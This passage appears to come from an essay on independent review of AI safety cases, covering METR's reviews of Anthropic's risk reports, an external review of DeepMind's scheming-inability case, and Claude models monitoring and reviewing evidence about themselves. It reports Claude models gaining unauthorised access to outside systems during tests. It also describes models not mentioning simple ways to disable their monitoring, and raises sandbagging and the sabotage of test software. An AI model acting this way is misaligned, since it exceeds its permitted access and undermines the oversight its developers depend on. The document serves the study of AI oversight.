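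METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are real evidence, but relying on them resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". They make it less likely that the model misbehaves openly and often, but barely reduce the chance that it is waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* acknowledges that a model might hold back for months to avoid getting caught, but considers this very unlikely to happen without earlier warning signs.

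A developer can also have no recorded incidents because it hasn't found them. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered this only after it found, in August, a set of test transcripts that an earlier search had missed. The incident isn't strong evidence of bad intentions, because the model's instructions described the setting as a simulation. In its review of the pilot, METR had already recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, to make its claims of finding none more convincing.

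### Sixteen answers to one question

The most instructive review covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. The section is about AI automating research and so advancing technology, including AI itself, faster than people can manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low, reasoning that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company and so was far from automating research.

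Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, which therefore no longer showed how far it was from the danger level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes what happened to the answers:

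| | Lowest answer ("<50% chance") | Higher answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic contacted the five again | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As the report counted them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the person still didn't answer no. METR's original review classed the miscount as a significant issue. METR also wrote an updated version of the review, expecting Anthropic to correct the sentence.

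A rule-based generator would probably have avoided this mistake. Given a table of 16 answers with one cell empty, it would have left one claim undeveloped. A language model might or might not have made the mistake, since "none of the participants" is a natural summary of 15 noes and a blank.

The lowest available answer, "<50%", is a much bigger problem. The result would have been the same whether all 16 respondents thought the chance of replacing researchers within three months was 1% or 45%, so the survey's trust ratio between those two possibilities is 1. A 45% chance would not be reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.

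Anthropic also followed up with only the five of 16 respondents whose answers implied more risk. None of the five gave a higher answer, but if three of the other eleven had also misread the question and would have given a higher answer on reflection, Anthropic would have missed them. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but people may still find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a direct message than to select one in a survey.

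The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Its introduction described the survey to staff as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next danger level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted whether anyone can answer such questions accurately, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

The survey was about whether AI could replace a researcher outright, so even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the reasoning. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, even if people still chose the direction. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the step from "can't fully automate research" to "the risk is low". It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research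 would be automated before other dangerous fields.

### Being right for the wrong reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. But it judged the evidence in the report inadequate, and said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

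Anthropic got the right answer, but when most systems are safe, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the method behind it is reliable. In the regulator's example, an assessor who declares all thousand pumps safe is right about 900 of them and wrong about every dangerous one. Anthropic's survey would have produced the same result over a wide range of capability levels, including some at which Opus 4.6 was much closer to replacing researchers.

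Anthropic's staff may well have known more than the survey recorded. In correspondence they gave METR further details, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes, and METR counted these as meaningful evidence of lower risk. A reader could reasonably accept the conclusion because competent people hold it, but that trust in the writers wouldn't extend to a machine that generated the same text.

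METR's grades can also mislead a hurried reader. It reserves "critical" for issues likely to change its view of the key conclusion, so outside evidence for that conclusion can lower the grades it gives to faults in the argument. METR graded none of the issues in this review critical, but it says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and, if that hadn't been enough, upgraded some of them. A review that graded whether the conclusion is true separately from whether the argument shows it would need to keep the two separate when grading each issue as well.

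### DeepMind's case against scheming

Google DeepMind published an argument that looks much more like a traditional safety case. Its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances, to cause such harm. Its tests are meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

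*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case by six people outside DeepMind. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months, and some had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

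The reviewers praised DeepMind's argument as unusually explicit but found that basic parts were missing. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind also didn't explain what would make the argument expire, although the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively working to give their models.

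A pattern with blanks for the system, its users and the meaning of severe harm would have made these gaps obvious if the generator had left those blanks unfilled. A language model might have filled them with plausible text, which the reviewers would then have had to check for accuracy.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. DeepMind supports it by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and describes the evidence as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a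 bad software release sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both it and the CrowdStrike outage were accidents. But a saboteur could make the same kind of change and call it a mistake, so the CrowdStrike example still weakens DeepMind's premise.

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by estimating, in effect, the results' trust ratio for each claim. They found moderate support for narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the more important claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They declined to publish numbers because the estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found the exercise useful for thinking but its output "not directly useful", so calculating trust ratios may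 be of limited use for real arguments.

Finally, the team built three counter-cases, structured arguments that the system had not been shown to be safe:

- **The tests can't carry the claim.** Nothing rules out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The situational-awareness tests are narrow, and the stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests.
- **Human oversight may not work as assumed.** AI systems act faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and can all fail in the same way at once. The people checking them get tired and defer to machines.
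- **Testing the product isn't enough.** Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also demand evidence about how an organisation builds and manages its systems.

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, so their long list of objections is unsurprising. Some of the objections concern the rules of CAE more than the reasoning. For instance, they fault the case for using an "or", although if severe harm requires two abilities, showing that the system lacks either one is enough. They also judged the case as support for a decision to deploy a model, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it that way. Such a decision requires a full hazard analysis, which a research paper can reasonably leave out. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

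In the main text of the review, the reviewers thank DeepMind for publishing the case and for its clarifications, but they include no reply to their criticisms. The review also gives little information about whether generative AI was used in its own preparation. A note says only that any use of generative AI in the paper follows ethical guidelines.

The six already had many of these doubts when they first read the case separately, before the structured analysis began. They suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing documents. So most of its weaknesses were visible, which is some advantage over an argument whose faults are hard to find.

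### From very low to low

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

Anthropic raised the rating because Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which it disclosed in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintained its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and said it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

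That was sensible. In terms of Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula, Anthropic left the doubt inside the argument unchanged and raised its estimate of the chance that the argument's assumptions were false. The decision also means the argument didn't determine the rating.

The argument in Anthropic's risk report may not support its overall rating of "very low" risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that one of the argument's eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. thezvi would have leaned towards "medium", but also notes that nobody has strictly defined these words. Without definitions, reviewers can't easily prove any of the ratings wrong.

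The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not cover the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The February report, written during that period, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time to low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

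This omission resembles the insulin pump's missing hazard, but on a larger scale. Every claim about the filtered traffic could have been true even though 133 million exchanges bypassed the filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so requests for help with a weapon in those exchanges would not have shown up in the review system. METR's May review couldn't have caught the omission because it didn't cover the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

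### Claude's part in the evidence about Claude

None of these reports is purely the work of people, even if people wrote every sentence. Anthropic has documented several ways in which Claude models supply or check the evidence about Claude models:

| Task | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring training tasks for incentives to seek power | Claude Opus 4.5, for the Opus 4.6 report | Anthropic |
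| Monitoring how staff use Claude inside the company | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | thezvi |
| Searching contractors' conversations for biological misuse | Claude Sonnet 5 | The Next Web |
| Searching test transcripts for further break-ins | Claude | Anthropic |
| Reviewing the August report's assessment of misalignment | Claude Mythos 5 | The Next Web |

Anthropic used a model's judgement as a premise in its argument that its training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and had it score each task from 0 to 100 for concern. No score exceeded 18. Anthropic acknowledges that this was an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition. The results exclude a small minority of tasks on which the grader failed to run. The footnote on the scoring gives no score for a task that researchers knew to be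 dangerous, so it is hard to say whether 18 is low. Opus 4.5 also came from a similar training process, and if that process had given it a blind spot about power-seeking, the scores would have looked just as good.

The monitoring has a similar weakness, although people at least look at some of the results. Two Claude models read much of what Claude does inside Anthropic, further software filters out false alarms, and researchers examine about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and that its models don't mention these when asked to guess the most important weaknesses. A model would leave them out if it didn't know about them, but also if it planned to use them.

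The searches are easier to assess. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the contractors' side of the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but it can't reveal misuse that the search failed to flag.

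After an AI agent's search missed the January break-in, Anthropic ran a much wider one over about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but with only four of them, a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find them all about a quarter of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any others, since all four came from tests built by the same partner.

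Anthropic came across the overlooked transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. As with the checklist in 2025, the company found its own mistake because it expected an outside reader.

The most unusual review of the draft came from an AI model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the assessment candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data. Finally, it wrote that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative about the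 models' alignment.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it would have needed more time to address the first two in detail. The criticisms deserve more trust than the praise. A misaligned model would have good reason to call the report faithful, but an employee can check the records to see whether a data mechanism failed repeatedly, no matter who raised the problem. Claude is therefore most useful here for pointing out possible problems that people can then check.

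It is less clear whether Claude also drafted any of the August report, because The Next Web describes Claude only as a searcher and reviewer. The Next Web also notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's openness makes it look worse than companies that have disclosed less.

### METR's second look at automated research

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report was published. METR reviewed two sections anyway, with very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

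For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive private data. By then Anthropic was instead testing whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress from its rate before AI began to help. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning, not as proof of danger. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident in this assessment.

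In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR had disputed only the evidence for a conclusion it shared, but by November it doubted one of the conclusions too. A survey whose lowest answer was "<50%" would have been far too coarse to settle that disagreement.

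## What independent review of a generated argument for an AI system requires

METR could dispute one of Anthropic's conclusions in November because it had seen data that the public had not. A reviewer of a generated argument needs that sort of access, as well as knowledge of how the generator produced the text. No published standard seems to describe such a review, but safety engineers already have rules for most of its parts.

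### Kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an international standard on checking systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the people checking a system did not help to develop it and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own analysis tools where possible, since a shared tool can cause both groups to miss the same error. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without asking the developers first. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget for checking, so they can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

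Bloomfield and Rushby note that more dangerous systems need more independent review. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, a colleague who didn't write the safety case may review it if the function is less dangerous. For the most dangerous functions, the reviewer has to be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release.

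METR's position at Anthropic meets some of these conditions better than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free tokens to use their models.

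Those conditions don't satisfy everyone. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

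The objection about revocation is hard to answer without a law. The objection about friendship is reasonable but weaker than when Gyges wrote in September, because METR has since publicly doubted one of Anthropic's conclusions.

All these rules assume that people wrote the argument. When a generator produced it, a reviewer can belong to a separate organisation, take no money and still repeat the generator's mistakes. For instance, a reviewer who gives the same files to the same language model relies on the same data and the same description of the system. Reviewers should therefore use a model from another developer, collect some evidence that the generator was not given, and write their own description of what the system contains and who uses it.

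Even well-resourced reviews may not be fully independent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its autumn assessment and that METR mostly used them for data analysis. Claude presumably helped analyse the evidence about how much it speeds up Anthropic's research. Secrecy makes it hard to send such data to a rival's model, but METR could repeat the main calculations with an open model running on Anthropic's premises.

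### The order of the review

Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's case against scheming, published a recommendation for almost every stage of their work. Most of their recommendations suit generated arguments too, with some additions:

| Step | For any safety case | Extra work for a generated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision and the claim | Agree what the case is for and exactly what it claims | Do this before the generator runs |
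| 2. Analyse the hazards | Finish before reading the developer's analysis | Avoid the generator's model and system description |
| 3. Obtain the generator's records | – | Get its inputs, version, prompts and rejected drafts |
| 4. Trace claims to evidence | Open the raw results | Check that each citation exists and supports its claim |
| 5. List shared assumptions | Note which claims would fail together | Include every model that wrote, graded or searched for evidence |
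| 6. Build a counter-case | Argue that nobody has shown the system to be safe | Have the generator argue that side too |
| 7. Record unresolved doubts | State who accepts each one and why | Keep the list where the generator can't edit it |
| 8. Name who answers for the case | Choose someone with authority over the decision | Question that person without the document |

Only the third step is wholly new, but the generator changes how reviewers should carry out all the others.

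### Before reading the argument

Reviewers first need to know what decision the argument is meant to support, because that determines how much a gap matters. A missing hazard analysis, for example, is forgivable in a research paper but not in the justification for a deployment. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case each wrote down what it might be for, and together they listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a decision to deploy the model to heading off regulation.

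The claim has to describe a system in use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because hazards depend on the surroundings. "Model M is safe" should become something like "Model M, version 3, with these tools and monitors, will not cause losses above $1 billion while our 400 engineers use it to write code before 1 March". If people leave such details open, a language model may fill in whichever ones the evidence supports.

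Reviewers should then work out for themselves how the system could do harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for ways a model might cause severe harm directly, and ways it might first weaken the company's defences and so leave an opening for its successor. The weakening needn't be deliberate, since staff may come to rely on the model too much. The team also estimated for itself how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could stop it.

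They recommend that reviewers do this alone, then in a group, and only then compare the results with the developer's. The order matters more when a language model wrote the argument, because models can be persuasive. Barrett and colleagues cite DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

Reviewers' first impressions are also worth keeping. At the end of the project, the team reread its early notes and found several significant points that the structured review hadn't developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have only part of it.

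### What the generator's records reveal

For a rule-based generator, reviewers need the design models, hazard tables, argument patterns and software, so they can run the generator again and check that it produces the same argument. For a language model, they need the files it could read, its exact version and settings, every prompt, and every draft.

Rejected drafts can contain doubts that the final version lacks. Suppose the first draft leaves a claim about monitoring undeveloped because nobody has tested the monitor at night, when few staff are there to read its alerts. An engineer tells the model to develop every claim, and the second draft cites a daytime test. A reviewer who sees only the second draft has to rediscover the problem. The drafts also show how many attempts the developer made, which matters because a convincing argument is weaker evidence if the developer picked it from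 forty attempts than if it was the first.

Reviewers can generate the argument again themselves, several times, from the same files. If ten runs all reach the same conclusion for different reasons, the prompt probably supplied the conclusion and the model generated reasons to fit it.

Barrett and colleagues ask developers for the prompts, tools, thresholds and model versions behind each test. They don't ask for the prompts behind the safety case itself, understandably, since they were reviewing a paper by named researchers. They also warn that a model used inside a company could sabotage the software that tests it. A model that writes the argument should therefore be able to read test results but not change them, and the records should show that its access was limited in this way.

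Engineers who expect outsiders to read their prompts may settle the argument by talking to each other and use the model only to write the final text. Keeping prompt logs can't prevent this, so reviewers still need to interview the people involved.

### From evidence to a counter-case

To trace a claim, a reviewer must open the raw results. If the claim is that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, the reviewer needs the transcripts, the rule for what counts as a catch, and proof that the company uses the tested version of the monitor in practice. Two members of Barrett's team each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, examined every element, and then criticised each other's work. If a generated case is too long for this, reviewers can trace every claim that the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest, provided they draw the sample themselves.

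As reviewers trace claims, they can note which ones would fail together and list the assumptions those claims share. If one model designed the tests, graded the answers and wrote the argument, the list should include that model's reliability, because all three depend on it.

A counter-case then combines the doubts into a single argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a similar idea, reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They point out that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. But this objection seems to treat two different ideas as one because they share a name. The "Risk Case" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod fire was a safety case under a new title, so the ministry's rejection of it doesn't count against having reviewers argue the other side.

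They have a better point about "paper safety", in which people write a safety case only to justify a decision they have already made. A counter-case could also become a formality, especially if a language model writes it and nobody has to respond to it.

Reviewers can easily test an argument written by a language model by giving the model the same files and asking it to argue that the system is unsafe. If the second argument is just as convincing, reviewers should give the original prose very little weight and look only at the evidence.

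Some doubts will remain after the review. DeepMind listed several about its own case and still expected the case to hold for the near future, but Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. For a generated argument, the list of doubts should be a separate document, because a language model can make an objection disappear by rewording the claim. Reviewers should remove a doubt from the list only when they have new evidence. Otherwise, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to do so explicitly.

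Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find criticism easier to give and take when it isn't personal. That is sensible, but if a machine wrote the safety case, perhaps nobody in the organisation has thought the argument through. After the Nimrod inquiry, the British military began appointing "duty holders", who are personally responsible for risks to life from the aircraft they oversee. An AI developer could appoint a duty holder for each safety case, and reviewers could ask that person what would make the top claim false and which test result was the most worrying. Someone who can't answer is in much the same position as the Nimrod's independent adviser, which signed off reports it hadn't read.

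### When a tool needs qualification

Reviewers could skip some of this work if they had good reason to trust the generator. The aviation and car industries have rules for deciding when engineers may rely on a software tool, a process called tool qualification.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires qualification if a tool replaces or reduces work that the standard demands and nobody verifies the tool's output. The required level depends on what the tool could get wrong:

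| Possible fault | Example | Level for the most critical software |
|---|---|---|
| The tool could put an error into the aircraft's software | A program that writes flight code | 1, the strictest |
| The tool could miss an error, and engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks too | A proof tool that lets a team drop some reviews | 4 |
| The tool could miss an error, but engineers skip only the check it performs | A program that runs tests | 5 |

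A companion standard, DO-330, sets out what each level involves. Engineers write down what the tool must do, test it against those requirements and control every change to it. At the strictest level, they develop the tool about as carefully as the flight software.

Under ISO 26262, car engineers first consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, they judge how likely someone is to notice the error. If someone almost certainly would, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the engineers have to qualify it by justifying their confidence in it, for instance by testing it or developing it to a safety standard. The qualification covers one version of the tool, in one configuration, for one use.

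The reasoning behind these rules also applies to argument generators, although the rules aren't about them and the generators' output doesn't run in an aircraft or car. A generator that leaves out a row of the hazard table introduces an error into the argument. A generator with a built-in completeness check can also fail to detect an error, which matters if people stop checking for themselves.

A rule-based generator fits this scheme well. Engineers can specify that it must write one claim for each row of a table, test it on hundreds of tables, and reasonably expect it to handle the next one correctly. If a small separate program confirms that the claims match the table, the generator may not need qualification.

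A language model is a poor fit for tool qualification because nobody can write an exact requirement for "gives sound reasons". A good test record is also weak evidence if slightly rewording a file can change the argument. The older aviation standard, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that always give the same output for the same input. Fixing a language model's settings makes it close to deterministic, but this makes its errors repeatable without making them rare. Each new version of the model would also need qualifying again.

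Engineers can still use a language model under these rules if they verify everything it writes. The aviation standard doesn't require them to qualify the model in that case, but a company that skips qualification can't cite the model's quality as a reason to check less.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

If a generated argument is only as good as its review, someone should measure how good the review is. This can be done by planting flaws in the argument and counting how many the reviewers find.

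Suppose reviewers catch all 30 flaws planted in a safety case. Their true miss rate might still be well above zero, because a team that misses 10% of flaws has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. Statisticians look for the miss rate, *m*, at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 9.5%

This is the 95% upper bound. After a perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of flaws gives nearly the same answer, here 10%.

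| Planted flaws | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 23.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Establishing a 1% miss rate would take 299 planted flaws. No safety case could contain that many and stay believable, so evaluators would have to test the same reviewers on many cases.

The bound also applies only to flaws like the planted ones. If the organisers mostly altered numbers and swapped citations, a perfect score shows only that the reviewers are good at catching those errors. Suppose a fifth of the real flaws are missing hazards or false assumptions, and the reviewers miss half of those. If they miss up to 9.5% of the other flaws, as the bound allows, their overall miss rate could be as high as 17.6%.

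Past reviews are a good source of realistic flaws, such as a blank survey answer counted as a no, an undefined term in the top claim, or a filter that doesn't cover one platform. The organisers should put some flaws in the evidence and the system description, not just in the text. They could use a language model to generate many flaws with little effort, but it should be a different model from the one that wrote the argument, which might produce only the kinds it can detect. The organisers must remove every planted flaw before anyone acts on the document.

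### What reviewers can see and publish

Most of this procedure depends on the developer's cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company could veto the release of its non-public information. METR stated that no redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

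METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports relied more on documents. METR (2026) saw the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on further private evidence, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such material out of the public report.

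On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) stresses that the company can't veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions.

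Three weeks later, METR published a detailed assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on work that began in August and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

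A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR could trace the claims to raw evidence, but its readers can't, so they have to trust METR much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to be optimistic. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could go further by repeating the most important steps in secret and publishing only whether it got the same result.

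OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks.

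| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Best internal models, with raw reasoning | Companies approve non-public details | METR publishes its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, with internal tools | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | No veto; METR can disclose whether its findings depend on redacted evidence |
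| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety case documentation | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |

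Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

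Transluce's terms are the most relevant to generated arguments because they cover safety case documentation. They don't mention prompts or drafts, so if a language model helped write the documentation, Transluce would have to ask for these records, and OpenAI could refuse. But Transluce has committed to publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least that committee will be able to compare them with the safety case.

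### What the law requires

None of these arrangements exists because a law requires it. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside review. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if a similar model has already gone through the process and the new one is at least as safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any.

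Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They include any available reports from the outside evaluators. These evaluators test the model, but the Code doesn't require them to review the developer's argument.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely resembles California's law.

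None of the three addresses machine-written safety documents. A developer may let a language model write its whole framework or report without disclosing this, but it remains responsible for the contents. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Courts have yet to decide whether it is reasonable to publish a sentence that a language model wrote and nobody checked. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to disclose which claims a machine wrote and who verified them.

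### Months of review, weeks between releases

Thorough review is slow. METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and addressed essentially one question. Barrett's team needed three months for a single round of criticism. Developers may release a new model every few weeks. By the time METR published its review of the February risk report in May, Anthropic had already moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

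A generator can rewrite the argument for each new model in an afternoon, but reviewers can't start from nothing every time. Some of their work should carry over:

| Earlier work | When reviewers can reuse it |
|---|---|
| Their own hazard analysis | The users, tools and setting are the same, and the model has no important new abilities |
| Review of argument patterns and rules | Nobody has changed them |
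| Qualification of a rule-based generator | The version, configuration and use are the same |
| A claim traced to evidence | The claim, the evidence and the part of the system it describes are all unchanged |
| The counter-case | As a list of objections to check again |
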